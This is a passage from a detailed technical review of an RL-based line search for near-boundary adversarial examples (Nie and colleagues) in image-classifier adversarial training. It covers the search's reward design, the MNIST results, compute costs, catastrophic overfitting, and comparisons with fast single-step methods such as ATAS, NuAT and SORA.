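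The search stops at the first hit or when it reaches the maximum number of steps. The algorithm then limits ε_total to between zero and ε_max. Because it applies this limit only after the search ends, the search can find a hit beyond ε_max. The classifier then trains on the image at ε_max instead, and that image's confidence gap may be well above 0.1.

### One search, step by step

The two-class example from the discussion of line searches, with its boundary at ε = 0.2075, can also illustrate this method. The steps in the table are invented but stay within the limits above, and P is 10.

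| Evaluation | Step | ε_total | Correct class | Other class | Confidence gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.9995 | – |
| 1 | +0.063 | 0.063 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.994 | −0.73 |
| 2 | +0.063 | 0.125 | 0.964 | 0.036 | 0.927 | −0.72 |
| 3 | +0.063 | 0.188 | 0.684 | 0.316 | 0.367 | −0.59 |
| 4 | +0.025 | 0.213 | 0.443 | 0.557 | −0.114 | −0.53 |
| 5 | −0.008 | 0.205 | 0.523 | 0.477 | 0.045 | +10 |

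The first three steps are as long as the limits allow. The fourth goes slightly too far, and the fifth comes back into the band. The total undiscounted reward is about 7.4.

A better policy would have made the fourth step 0.017 and finished there, for a total of about 8.0. No policy could have finished in three evaluations, because three steps of the maximum size reach only 0.188. With this limit on the step size, even a perfect policy needs as many evaluations in this example as bisection did, and twice as many as interpolation.

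### Two errors in the printed algorithm

The pseudocode contains two mistakes that would matter to anyone who tried to reimplement the method from it.

As printed, the main loop runs while the step count exceeds the maximum or the reward is positive. The count starts at zero with no reward yet, so the loop would never begin. The printed condition is the one for stopping, so the loop should continue while the count is below the maximum and the reward is not positive.

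The second mistake is that the pseudocode copies the new state over the old one before storing both in the buffer. The critic needs to learn from pairs of states, one before the step and one after it, but each record would contain the new state twice, so the critic could not learn what a step does. Moving the copy to the end of the loop fixes this. A policy trained on the faulty records could hardly have performed as well as the published one, so the errors are probably in the text and not in the program that Nie and colleagues ran.

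### What the Markov proof covers

Reinforcement learning algorithms such as soft actor-critic assume a Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Nie and colleagues offer a short proof that their search has this property.

Every step moves the image along the same direction, so the altered image depends only on the sum of the steps. Two steps of 0.03, one step of 0.06, and a step of 0.08 followed by one of −0.02 all lead to the same image. For a given classifier and starting image, the current altered image therefore determines what the next step will do, whichever steps led to it.

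This is correct as long as the program computes the altered image from the original and the sum of the steps, as the formula for the state does. If the program changed the image step by step and clipped the pixels each time, the result would also depend on the order of the steps. For example, trying to brighten a white pixel by 0.1 would leave it white, and darkening it by 0.1 would then leave it darker than it began.

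But the proof concerns the altered image, and the policy receives only four numbers, which can be the same for images that respond differently to the same step. Suppose two images have each moved 0.12 in two steps of 0.06, and the classifier now gives each a probability of 0.73 for the correct class and 0.27 for the other. The difference between the logits is about 1 in both cases. If it falls by 40 per unit of ε on the first image and by 20 on the second, the boundary is 0.025 away on the first and 0.05 away on the second. The policy has to output the same step for both. A step just under 0.025 gives a hit on the first image but leaves a gap of about 0.25 between the probabilities on the second, while a step just under 0.05 takes the first image well past the boundary.

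The previous probabilities would distinguish the two images. One step earlier, the logit difference was 3.4 on the first and 2.2 on the second, which shows how steeply the difference falls on each. Interpolation uses this information, but the state omits it. The last step length is only a partial substitute, since it measures how far the image moved but not how the classifier's output changed.

Haarnoja and colleagues faced a similar problem when they trained a four-legged robot to walk. Because of delays and contact with the ground, the current sensor readings did not fully determine what would happen next, which they warn can seriously impair learning. They therefore built the state from the current and the last five readings and actions. Here, adding the two previous probabilities would probably be enough. That would enlarge the state from four numbers to six and require no extra classifier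 evaluations, but Nie and colleagues don't report trying it.

Using probabilities as inputs causes another difficulty, because far from the boundary they are all close to 0 or 1. Logit differences of 8 and 16 are very different starting points, but they give the correct class probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.9999999. At the start of a search, the policy therefore receives nearly the same input for a fairly confident prediction as for an extremely confident one, and its first step will be much the same for most images. Using the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities would avoid this, because it equals the logit difference.

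The method may still work despite the gap in the proof. A policy can do well without a complete state if most images respond to a step in a similar way, because it can learn the typical response and correct its errors as it goes. But the theory does not guarantee that the method works, so the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

### What the reward measures

The penalty for a miss varies little with distance from the boundary. The confidence gap is never larger than 1 in absolute value, so the penalty is always between 0.50 and 0.73. The reward therefore depends mostly on the number of steps.

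The variation in penalty could affect longer searches. Three misses far from the boundary incur a total penalty of up to 2.19, while four misses very close to it incur little more than 2.00, so the slower search can receive the higher reward. This should rarely matter, since every search starts far from the boundary and incurs similar penalties on the way. A constant penalty for each miss would be simpler and would probably give much the same policy.

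#### How large should the success reward be?

Nie and colleagues derive a value for P from two requirements. A search that ends in a hit should never have a negative total reward, and the reward should distinguish clearly between fast and slow searches. Their formula adds up the area under the penalty curve on each side of the target band. For a band from 0 to 0.1, this is

P = ∫₀¹ 1/(1 + e^(−L)) dL + ∫₀.₁¹ 1/(1 + e^(−L)) dL ≈ 0.62 + 0.57 = 1.19

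This value does not satisfy the first requirement. Two misses far from the boundary already bring a total penalty of as much as 1.46, and three misses bring at least 1.50 wherever they occur, so any search that hits on the fourth evaluation or later would have a negative total. The formula integrates the penalty over the possible gap values, but the total reward is a sum over steps, and a search can take many steps.

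For training, they replace the formula with another minimum, the maximum number of steps times the largest possible penalty. With ten steps, this is 10 × 0.731 = 7.31. This minimum does guarantee a positive total, because a search that succeeds on its last step has had at most nine misses, with penalties totaling no more than 6.58. The MNIST test uses P = 10, above this minimum and more than eight times the value from the original formula.

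Nie and colleagues address the second requirement with another proof. They define the distinction between two positive rewards as their ratio, and show that a smaller P gives a larger ratio between the totals of a fast and a slow search. For example, suppose one search misses once, another misses four times, and each miss subtracts 0.6. With P = 10, the totals are 9.4 and 7.6, a ratio of 1.24. With P = 7.31, they are 6.71 and 4.91, a ratio of 1.37. They conclude that the best P is the smallest one that keeps the total positive, which they take to be the value from their formula.

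The algebra is right, but the comparison should use the difference between the two totals instead of their ratio, because reinforcement learning maximises the expected total reward. In this example the difference is 1.8 for either value of P. The total doesn't need to be positive either, because the program can't give up early. After each miss it must take another step, which may bring another penalty, until it reaches the limit. Hitting as soon as possible would therefore be worthwhile even if P were zero. The size of P matters mainly when the policy has to choose between saving a few steps on easy images and improving its chance of eventually hitting the difficult ones.

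The choice of P also affects what the temperature should be. Haarnoja and colleagues explain that in ordinary reinforcement learning, multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, but with an entropy bonus the temperature has to change too. If P is very large and the temperature stays the same, the bonus is too small to encourage exploration.

This could help explain Nie and colleagues' results from training policies with several values of P. A smaller P generally gave a higher final hit rate. A moderate increase sped up training, but they called extreme values "disastrous". They interpreted the first result as support for their proof, but an effect of scale on the balance between reward and exploration would fit all of these results. An experiment that adjusted the temperature together with P could distinguish between the two explanations.

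### The MNIST test

Nie and colleagues compared search methods on a small classifier for handwritten digits, with its weights fixed. They trained the policy for one pass through the MNIST training set and froze it. They then ran every method on the 9,914 of the 10,000 test digits that the classifier labels correctly.

The last two columns follow from the published totals. The figures per hit include the evaluations spent on failed searches.

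| Method | Maximum evaluations | Hits | Hit rate | Total evaluations | Per digit | Per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps of 0.03 | 10 | 708 | 7.14% | 95,890 | 9.7 | 135 |
| Fixed steps of 0.01 | 30 | 2,015 | 20.32% | 271,160 | 27.4 | 135 |
| Bisection | 5 | 4,110 | 41.46% | 45,567 | 4.6 | 11.1 |
| Bisection | 10 | 8,444 | 85.17% | 59,176 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Policy | 5 | 8,765 | 88.41% | 32,337 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
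| Policy | 10 | 9,599 | 96.82% | 35,398 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

(The original table prints 41.36% for bisection with five evaluations, but 4,110 hits out of 9,914 is 41.46%.)

With a limit of ten evaluations, the policy succeeds on more digits than bisection and uses 40% fewer evaluations. Even with a limit of five, it does better than bisection with a limit of ten. These differences are too large to come from chance variation among the test digits. It is less certain that another policy trained the same way would do as well, because each setting has only one result.

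If the 3 units for the gradient are also counted, the average search takes about 6.6 units with the policy and 9.0 with bisection, so the saving falls to 27%.

#### Why the fixed steps do so badly

The fixed-step results show how narrow the band is. A fixed-step search gets a hit only if one of its evenly spaced points falls in the band, so its hit rate should be roughly the band's width divided by the step size. The hit rate was 7.14% with steps of 0.03 and 20.32% with steps of 0.01, which implies widths of about 0.0021 and 0.0020. Both estimates are less than half the width of the band in the invented example.

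We can also estimate where the boundary is from the totals. If every failed search used all its evaluations, the successful ones took an average of 5.4 steps of 0.03 or 17 steps of 0.01, so they ended at around 0.16 to 0.17. Steps of 0.002 would be short enough to land in a band of this width, but would need about 80 evaluations to reach it. Fixed steps are therefore a very weak baseline, and the comparison that matters is with bisection.

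#### Was the bisection set up well?

Nie and colleagues don't state the upper end of the interval they used for bisection. Their results suggest that it was too low.

Bisection missed 1,470 digits, and the policy's results show that at least 1,155 of these have a point in the band somewhere on the line. A shortage of halvings does not seem to explain the misses. Ten halvings should be more than enough, since they would shrink even an interval from 0 to 1 to 0.001, half the average width of the band. The hits that came after the fifth evaluation also took only 6.4 evaluations on average, so most of them must have come on the sixth or seventh, and few later.

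The result with five evaluations also suggests that the search interval was too short for some digits. Five halvings divide the interval into 32 parts. If a band 0.0021 wide contains one of the dividing points 41% of the time, the points are about 0.005 apart and the whole interval is about 0.16 long. The fixed-step searches found their hits close to that distance. Bisection could not reach a boundary further out, however many halvings it used. This estimate is rough because it treats the band as equally wide on every digit, but a short interval explains the misses better than a shortage of evaluations does.

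A longer interval would raise the hit rate and add few evaluations. For a band 0.002 wide, bisection between 0 and 0.3 would need about 6.3 evaluations on average and at most eight. In a better-designed test, the policy could therefore lose most of its advantage in hit rate, but it would probably still need fewer evaluations than bisection.

#### How close is the policy to its limit?

When the policy finds a hit, it takes about 3.4 evaluations on average, again assuming that failed searches use all ten. If the longest step is 0.063, a boundary at 0.165 is at least three steps away. The policy thus seems close to the minimum possible under its step-size limit, and that limit may account for many of the evaluations it still needs. Allowing longer steps might reduce the number further, but it would also make overshooting easier.

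### What the comparison leaves out

Interpolation is the most important missing baseline. It needs no training, it measures the slope on each image instead of relying on a typical one, and its steps can be any length. In the invented example it needed two evaluations. Real classifiers are less regular, and a band only 0.002 wide is hard to hit, so it might need three or four on MNIST, which would still match the policy. Without this comparison, the test shows that a trained policy beats bisection, but not that training is needed.

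Even if a trained network is useful, it doesn't have to be trained with reinforcement learning. If the direction is fixed and the classifier is frozen, a program could use a long bisection to locate the boundary precisely for each training image. Each point on the way there would then be a training example, labeled with its remaining distance to the target. Supervised learning could fit a network to these examples without a critic, rewards or exploration. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning may not be the only way to model the relation between step size and distance, and they expect a better method to reduce the computation further.

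The totals also exclude the evaluations used to train the policy. At the trained policy's rate of 3.6 evaluations per digit, one pass through the 60,000 digits of the MNIST training set takes about 210,000 evaluations. An untrained policy will need more, up to 600,000. The trained policy saves 2.4 evaluations per digit compared with bisection, so it would have to search between about 90,000 and 250,000 further digits to save as many evaluations as its training used. If the classifier stayed the same, the policy could do this in a few passes through the data. But in adversarial training the classifier keeps changing, and the policy needs occasional retraining.

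### What the policy itself costs

Counting evaluations of the classifier treats the policy as free. It is a network too, and the algorithm runs it before every step.

The policy has two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. It has about 4,000 weights between the four inputs and the first hidden layer, 1,024 × 1,024 between the two hidden layers, and one or two thousand between the second hidden layer and the output. Each weight requires one multiplication, so a single call to the policy takes about 1.05 million multiplications.

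The MNIST classifier is smaller than this. It has two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, followed by two ordinary layers:

| Layer | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| First convolution, 16 filters | 50,176 |
| Second convolution, 32 filters | 401,408 |
| First ordinary layer, 1,568 inputs to 100 outputs | 156,800 |
| Second ordinary layer, 100 inputs to 10 outputs | 1,000 |
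| Total | 609,384 |

(The published description gives the first ordinary layer 1,538 inputs, but the convolutions produce 7 × 7 × 32 = 1,568 numbers, so this must be a misprint.)

Choosing the step size therefore takes 1.7 times as much arithmetic as evaluating the classifier at the new point. On MNIST, the policy uses 3.6 evaluations per digit, 40% fewer than bisection, but each search takes about 5.9 million multiplications, 63% more than bisection's 3.6 million.

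A smaller policy might avoid this. Haarnoja and colleagues used two hidden layers of 256 units for all their simulated control tasks, including a humanoid with 21 controlled joints. In this search, a policy of that size would take only about 0.067 million multiplications per call. If it needed no more evaluations than the larger policy, the total per digit would fall to about 2.4 million multiplications, a third less than bisection. A problem with four inputs and one output seems unlikely to need a larger network than a simulated humanoid does, but Nie and colleagues report only the larger size.

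For larger classifiers, calling the policy adds little computation. Nie and colleagues use a version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, in their experiments on colour images. One forward pass on a CIFAR-10 image takes about 560 million multiplications, so a call to the policy adds about 0.2%. At that scale, the number of classifier evaluations is a fair measure of how much computation a search takes.

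Training the policy takes much more arithmetic than calling it. One update uses a batch of 512 stored steps, and for each step the algorithm runs and adjusts the actor and both critics. By a rough count, this equals 16 policy calls per step, or about 8.6 billion multiplications per update. The MNIST classifier could perform about 14,000 evaluations with that much arithmetic, and the policy saved only about 24,000 over the entire test, so two updates cancel the saving. For ResNet-18, however, one update equals only about 15 forward passes on single images. The total arithmetic for training then depends on how many updates the policy needs each time the classifier has changed too much for it, and Nie and colleagues do not give that number.

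## Joining the search to single-step attacks

Most of the computation in MMA training and IAAT goes into PGD's repeated gradients. Nie and colleagues calculate the gradient once for each unaltered image, then search along its sign using only forward passes. Counting a forward pass as one unit, this saves 27 of the 30 units that the attack takes in PGD-10 training, not counting the search's forward passes. On MNIST, replacing bisection with the trained policy saved only 2.4 units. Most of the saving therefore comes from using a single gradient, which any line search could do.

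Networks trained with one attack gradient per image can suddenly lose their robustness, and preventing this can take more computation than the search itself.

### The training loop

For each batch, the algorithm of Nie and colleagues works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at each unaltered image.
2. For each image, let the policy search along the gradient's sign for a perturbation size ε, and limit the result to between zero and ε_max.
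3. Build the altered images, x + ε · sign(gradient).
4. Work out the hit rate, and retrain the policy if the average over the last ten batches is below 90%.
5. Update the classifier's weights on the altered images.

The loss in the last step is ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty Ω with weight λ:

loss = L(θ, x_adv, y) + λ · Ω(x, y, θ)

The penalty discourages this kind of collapse. Nie and colleagues did not adopt the special losses of MMA and IAAT, because they expected training on images this close to the boundary to be enough. They say their experiments confirmed this, but they show no comparison.

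As printed, the loop reads only one batch per epoch, which would give about 40 weight updates in the whole run. An inner loop over the batches must be missing.

On CIFAR-10, the learning rate varies for 30 epochs and then stays at 0.001 for ten more. The penalty weight λ is 0.2 for an ε_max of 8/255 and 0.356 for 10/255. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, λ is 2.5 or more, and ε_max rises gradually from zero over the first five epochs because training otherwise fails. Since λ has to be about ten times as large on SVHN as on CIFAR-10, it needs tuning, and each value tried requires another training run.

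#### When the policy needs retraining

Every weight update changes how the classifier responds to steps, and the 90% rule detects when the policy has become too inaccurate.

The hit rate presumably covers only correctly classified images, as in the MNIST test. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks typically misclassify more than a tenth of the unaltered test images. If these counted as misses, the hit rate would rarely reach 90% and the policy would need retraining almost constantly. The search presumably also counts hits at any ε, including those above ε_max. If the rule counted hits only after limiting ε to ε_max, the policy would again need near-constant retraining, because many images in a robust network are still far from the boundary at ε_max.

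Nie and colleagues say that the policy needs only a few updates for every few hundred updates of the classifier. They do not report how often they retrained the policy, how long that took or how much compute it used. Their remark could mean two things, which require very different amounts of compute. If "update" means a single adjustment of the policy's weights, each takes about as much arithmetic as 15 forward passes of ResNet-18. With three policy updates for every 300 classifier updates, in batches of 128 images, the added compute per training image is then practically zero.

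If it means a whole round of retraining, it could require substantial computation. Suppose each round searches ten batches, with five evaluations per image and one weight adjustment per evaluation. A round takes about 102,000 units of computation, and three rounds add 8 units per training image. These numbers are invented, but they show that retraining could take more computation than the search.

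### Free adversarial training and random starts

Nie and colleagues build on a family of methods called fast adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues proposed one of the earliest, free adversarial training, in 2019. One backward pass can produce the gradients for both the weights and the image, so the algorithm uses each pass to update both the network and the perturbation. It trains on the same batch several times in a row to give the perturbation more than one step, and carries the perturbation over to the next batch. It makes correspondingly fewer passes through the data, so the total computation matches that of ordinary training.

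Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that the repeats mattered less than the fact that the perturbation did not start at zero. They went back to FGSM and gave it a random start:

δ = clip( η + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y)) )

Here η is random noise of up to ε per pixel, α is the step size, and the clipping keeps every pixel's change within ε. This takes 6 units per image, the same as plain FGSM training.

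They then measured how long each method took to reach 45% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10. All three used half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rose and then fell.

| Method | Units per image | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, 8 repeats | 3 | 13.1 | 80 | 17.4 |
| Random-start FGSM | 6 | 25.4 | 15 | 6.3 |
| PGD-7 | 24 | 104.9 | 10 | 17.5 |

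(For free adversarial training, each repeat counts towards the epochs, so 80 epochs are ten passes through the data.)

The units in the table come from the counting rule, and they predict the measured times well. One unit takes 4.2 to 4.4 seconds per epoch for all three methods. The table also shows that time per epoch is not enough to compare the methods, because free adversarial training has the shortest epochs but needs so many that it takes as long as PGD-7.

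In their headline comparison, Wong and colleagues set their six minutes of training against the 80 hours of the original PGD training. Only a small part of that difference comes from the attack. The original PGD-7 code took 83 hours on their hardware, with a different network, and the faster schedule and arithmetic cut PGD-7 to 17.5 minutes. Switching to random-start FGSM then made training about 2.8 times faster.

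Random-start FGSM was also not quite as good as PGD. When both methods trained for longer, PGD-7 reached 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, while random-start FGSM reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. The FGSM result used a step of 10/255 and depended heavily on the settings. With a step of 16/255, or with no random start, robust accuracy was zero.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. During single-step training, the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the single-step attack used in training. It has overfitted to that attack, whereas overfitting usually means doing well on training images and badly on new ones. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which, around epoch 13, FGSM accuracy jumped on both training and test images just as PGD-10 accuracy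 on the test images fell.

The collapse is fast. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a network with plain FGSM and saw its PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images fall from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a repeat with more frequent checkpoints, the fall took about 75 batches. Meanwhile, accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%, so someone tracking only clean accuracy and accuracy against the training attack would think the run was going well.

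#### How to detect it

The direct way to catch catastrophic overfitting is to run PGD on a small batch during training and stop when accuracy against it drops, as Wong and colleagues did. Stopping early kept robust accuracy at 38.9% in their run without a random start, but clean accuracy was only 71% because training ended too soon.

A PGD-10 check on 128 images takes about 3,800 units, a little over 1% of an epoch of random-start FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Since a collapse can take fewer than 100 of the roughly 390 batches in an epoch, one check per epoch may come too late. A check every 50 batches would add about 10% to the training time. The check also needs a strong enough attack, because accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% during the collapse in Pan's run.

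Some warning signs take less computation to detect. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) measures the cosine of the angle between two gradients with respect to the image, one from making the adversarial example and one from training on it. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way. Training already computes almost everything this needs. In one of the paper's FGSM runs, the cosine began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Pan tracked a related cosine, between the directions of the training attack and PGD, which fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse.

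Another early sign is an adversarial example with a lower loss than the original input. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few such examples appear before the collapse.

#### Why the step size matters

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, examined how the network classifies images between the original and the FGSM example. After catastrophic overfitting, the network might correctly label a picture of a dog and the same picture perturbed to the full radius, but mislabel it under a smaller perturbation in the same direction. FGSM tests only the full-radius perturbation, so training never corrects the error, whereas PGD takes smaller steps and finds it.

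They measured this distortion on images that the network classified correctly both before and after the full FGSM step. It is the share of these images that the network misclassified at one or more of 100 points along the step. In a 200-epoch run of random-start FGSM training, distortion appeared in epoch 22, just as accuracy against PGD-7 fell. Robustness recovered when the distortion disappeared, around epoch 45. After epoch 72, the distortion returned and robustness was lost again for the rest of the run.

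Teymourian and colleagues found the same pattern in a network trained at 8/255. It resisted FGSM steps of 6/255 well, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255.

A step size fitted to each image could help, because it trains the network on points at many distances. The search of Nie and colleagues does this only in part. The policy's longest forward step is probably 16/255, twice the usual radius, so it can jump over a region of errors without testing any point in it. The search also starts from the unaltered image without random noise, so nearly every pixel within one altered image moves by the same amount. Wong and colleagues suspect that FGSM without a random start fails for a similar reason, since the network is never trained on pixel changes between zero and ε.

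Adjusting the step size for each image may not be enough to prevent this collapse. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* reports it with a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that estimates each image's distance to the boundary.

### The gradient-alignment penalty

Nie and colleagues rely on a penalty that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020:

Ω = average of [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y), ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

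The noise η is random within the radius. If the loss were linear around the image, the gradient would be the same everywhere in that region, the penalty would be zero, and a single FGSM step would find the worst point within the radius. The penalty pushes the network towards this linearity. When the loss rises and then falls along the FGSM direction, the gradients differ, so the penalty discourages the distortion that Kim and colleagues described.

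It is expensive because the loss now contains gradients. To update the weights, the program has to work out how these gradients would change with each weight, which means differentiating a second time. Three groups measured the effect on training time:

- Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in 0.57 hours with the penalty and 0.22 hours with random-start FGSM. On a larger network the times were 3.82 and 1.67 hours.
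- Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, measured 5,612 seconds with the penalty and 1,902 without.
- Kim and colleagues measured 13.6 and 3.2 hours.

If random-start FGSM takes 6 units, the penalty adds between 8 and 20. The range is probably wide because of differences in code and hardware, but even the lowest figure is more than twice the 3.6 units that the policy's search takes. The penalty also needs so much memory that Huang and colleagues could not use it to train ResNet-50 on ImageNet with their GPUs.

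Nie and colleagues report no run without the penalty, so it is unknown whether their search alone would have prevented the collapse, or how often the collapse would have happened.

### Testing several points along the line

Kim and colleagues prevent the distortion by looking for it. Their method tests evenly spaced points along the FGSM direction and trains on the nearest one that the network gets wrong:

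1. Add random noise to the image, compute one gradient and form the perturbation δ as in random-start FGSM.
2. Run the network on the c points x + δ/c, x + 2δ/c, and so on up to x + δ.
3. Train on the first of these points that the network misclassifies.
4. If it misclassifies none of them, train on x + δ. If it was already wrong before the gradient step, train on the unaltered image.

(In the printed pseudocode, an image that survives every test receives only the smallest perturbation, δ/c. This contradicts the text and must be a misprint.)

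This is also a search for near-boundary examples, though a coarse one. With three points and a perturbation of 8/255, the training image can be up to 2.7 brightness levels past the boundary. But evenly spaced points can find the region of errors that causes the trouble even when the network classifies the far end correctly, a case where bisection wouldn't check between the ends. The points also don't depend on each other, so a GPU can process them all at once, whereas the policy needs the result of each step before choosing the next.

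By the counting rule, the method takes 6 + c units, or 9 with three points. That is the same as PGD-2. Kim and colleagues trained each network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with these results:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 84.5% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| Two points | 86.8% | 30.9% | 3.5 |
| Three points | 87.7% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| Four points | 87.8% | 32.2% | 4.4 |
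| Gradient alignment | 83.9% | 30.9% | 13.6 |
| PGD-2 | 86.6% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| PGD-7 | 84.4% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

Each test point added about 0.3 hours, while each additional PGD step added about 1.3 hours. A forward pass thus took about a quarter as long as a PGD step, slightly less than the third that the counting rule predicts. This supports searching with forward passes alone.

The method did not collapse in any of these runs, and a further experiment suggests this was because it fitted the perturbation to each image. Kim and colleagues recorded the average perturbation size their method used in each epoch, then trained another network using that epoch's average for every image. This network collapsed, although its perturbations were just as large on average.

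AutoAttack accuracy with three points was seven percentage points lower than with PGD-7. PGD-2 also did slightly better and took about half an hour longer, though results varied by about two percentage points between runs.

Later results were less favorable. When Huang and colleagues used the method to train networks on CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy was 1.1% for ResNet-18 and zero for a larger network. Pan and Yao used a different training schedule and got 18.8% on the same data. Testing points along one line evidently does not prevent every collapse, perhaps because errors can develop in other directions.

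### A step size from the gradient's length

Huang and colleagues avoid the search. To find which images cause the collapse, they divided CIFAR-10 by the average length of each image's gradient during training. A small change to an image with a long gradient has a large effect on the loss. When they provoked a collapse with a step of 14/255, the loss first became distorted around the tenth of the images with the longest gradients. When they trained on parts of the data separately, training also collapsed at smaller step sizes on the parts with long gradients.

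Their method, ATAS, therefore gives these images shorter steps. For each image, it keeps a running average v of the squared gradient length and sets the step to

α = γ / (c + √v)

On CIFAR-10, c is 0.01 and γ/c is 16/255. An image with a gradient length close to zero gets a step of 16/255, one with a length of 0.01 gets 8/255, and one with a length of 0.03 gets 4/255. ATAS starts each attack at the image's adversarial example from the previous epoch, so short steps can add up to the full radius over several epochs.

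ATAS takes 6 units, the same as random-start FGSM, because the attack needs the gradient anyway. Huang and colleagues compared ATAS with other methods on ResNet-18. In the table, ATTA is ATAS with a fixed step size.

| Method | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | Hours, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 43.0% | 19.7% | 0.22 |
| Gradient alignment | 43.4% | 19.4% | 0.57 |
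| Kim and colleagues | 37.1% | 1.1% | 0.61 |
| ATTA | 42.5% | 21.0% | 0.30 |
| ATAS | 45.4% | 22.6% | 0.30 |
| PGD-10 | 46.0% | 23.0% | 1.23 |

The comparison between ATAS and ATTA is the most informative because they differ only in step size. Adapting the step size added almost three points on CIFAR-10 and no training time. ATAS came within a point of PGD-10 on both datasets in about a quarter of the time. The gap was wider on a larger network, where ATAS reached 48.7% on CIFAR-10 and PGD-10 reached 51.3%. ATAS still avoided the collapse to zero that occurred with random-start FGSM on that network.

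ATAS adjusts how far the perturbation moves in one epoch rather than keeping it near the boundary. The perturbation can still reach the full radius, whether or not it crosses the boundary on the way. The results therefore show that fitting the step size to each image can prevent the collapse with little compute, but not that training near the boundary is useful.

### What one combined step costs

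The cost per image of the method of Nie and colleagues can now be estimated, assuming that the search takes as many evaluations as on MNIST:

| Part | Units |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the unaltered image | 3 |
| Search, 3.6 evaluations | 3.6 |
| Weight update | 3 |
| Calls to the policy | about 0.01 |
| Gradient-alignment penalty | 8 to 20 |
| Retraining the policy | unknown |

Without the penalty and the retraining, the total is 9.6 units, less than a third of the 33 for PGD-10 training. The penalty raises the total to between about 18 and 30. That is still below PGD-10, but perhaps only slightly, and retraining could add enough to eliminate the difference.

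The policy accounts for little of the saving. Bisection took 6.0 evaluations on MNIST, so using it instead of the policy would raise the total from 18–30 units to 20–32. Preventing catastrophic overfitting with less computation would save much more than improving the search.

The MNIST count may also not carry over to CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the boundary was about three of the policy's longest steps away, whereas on CIFAR-10 one such step is longer than ε_max. The policy might therefore need fewer steps or overshoot more often.

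A simpler search could do better in adversarial training, which already supplies an upper limit for bisection, ε_max. The search could test ε_max first. If the network is still confidently right there, the search can stop, because the method would cut any larger perturbation back to ε_max. If the network is wrong, bisection between zero and ε_max finds the boundary.

With an ε_max of 8/255 and a target band as narrow as on MNIST, this takes at most five evaluations. If half the images pass the first test, the average is about 2.6, one fewer than the policy needed on MNIST, and there is nothing to retrain. The width of the band on CIFAR-10 is unknown, but each halving would add only about one evaluation for images that fail the first test.

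On a GPU, failed searches would slow the policy down further. The policy's search failed on about 3% of the MNIST digits, and at that rate nearly every batch of 128 would run for the full ten rounds.

### Single-step methods in 2026

The strongest recent single-step methods don't search for the boundary. Most of the best performers on CIFAR-10 use a penalty that compares the network's outputs rather than its gradients, which takes much less computation.

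Pan and Yao trained more than twenty fast methods with the same network, schedule and data. The method of Nie and colleagues was not among them. These are some of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs:

| Method | AutoAttack accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 43.1% | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 1,941 |
| Gradient alignment | 48.0% | 5,612 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 2,605 |
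| NuAT | 50.1% | 2,937 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 7,027 |

N-FGSM only makes the random start larger and drops the clipping. It was about as robust as gradient alignment and took a third of the time, so on this dataset the penalty that Nie and colleagues chose no longer seems worth the extra training time. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images. It came within half a point of PGD and took 42% as long. This small gap may come partly from the shared training recipe, which averages the network's weights over time. Without this averaging, PGD reached only 44.3%.

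Pan's own method has the highest published AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 among these fast methods, at 50.45%. It combines two penalties that compare the outputs for clean and altered images, one image by image and the other across the whole batch. By the counting rule it takes about 9 units, because the weight update covers the clean image as well as the altered one. With the penalties alone, half of the CIFAR-10 runs still collapsed.

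Pan therefore added a safeguard. After each epoch, the program measures PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. If accuracy has dropped too far below its best value, the program replaces the weights with their running average, which changes slowly and had stayed robust through the collapse. With this safeguard, none of the runs ended in a collapse. But the lead over NuAT is only about a third of a point, and Pan took the figures for the other methods from the benchmark that Pan and Yao had built, so an independent comparison would be useful.

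SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, uses neither a search nor a penalty. It sets one maximum step size for each batch:

α* = min( α_max, 0.02 / (1 − v) )

Here v is a running average, over earlier batches, of how well the gradient at the altered image still agrees with the original attack direction. It is close to 1 when the loss is nearly linear. Each colour value of each pixel then takes a random step between zero and α*. Training already computes all the gradients this needs, so the adjustment adds almost no computation.

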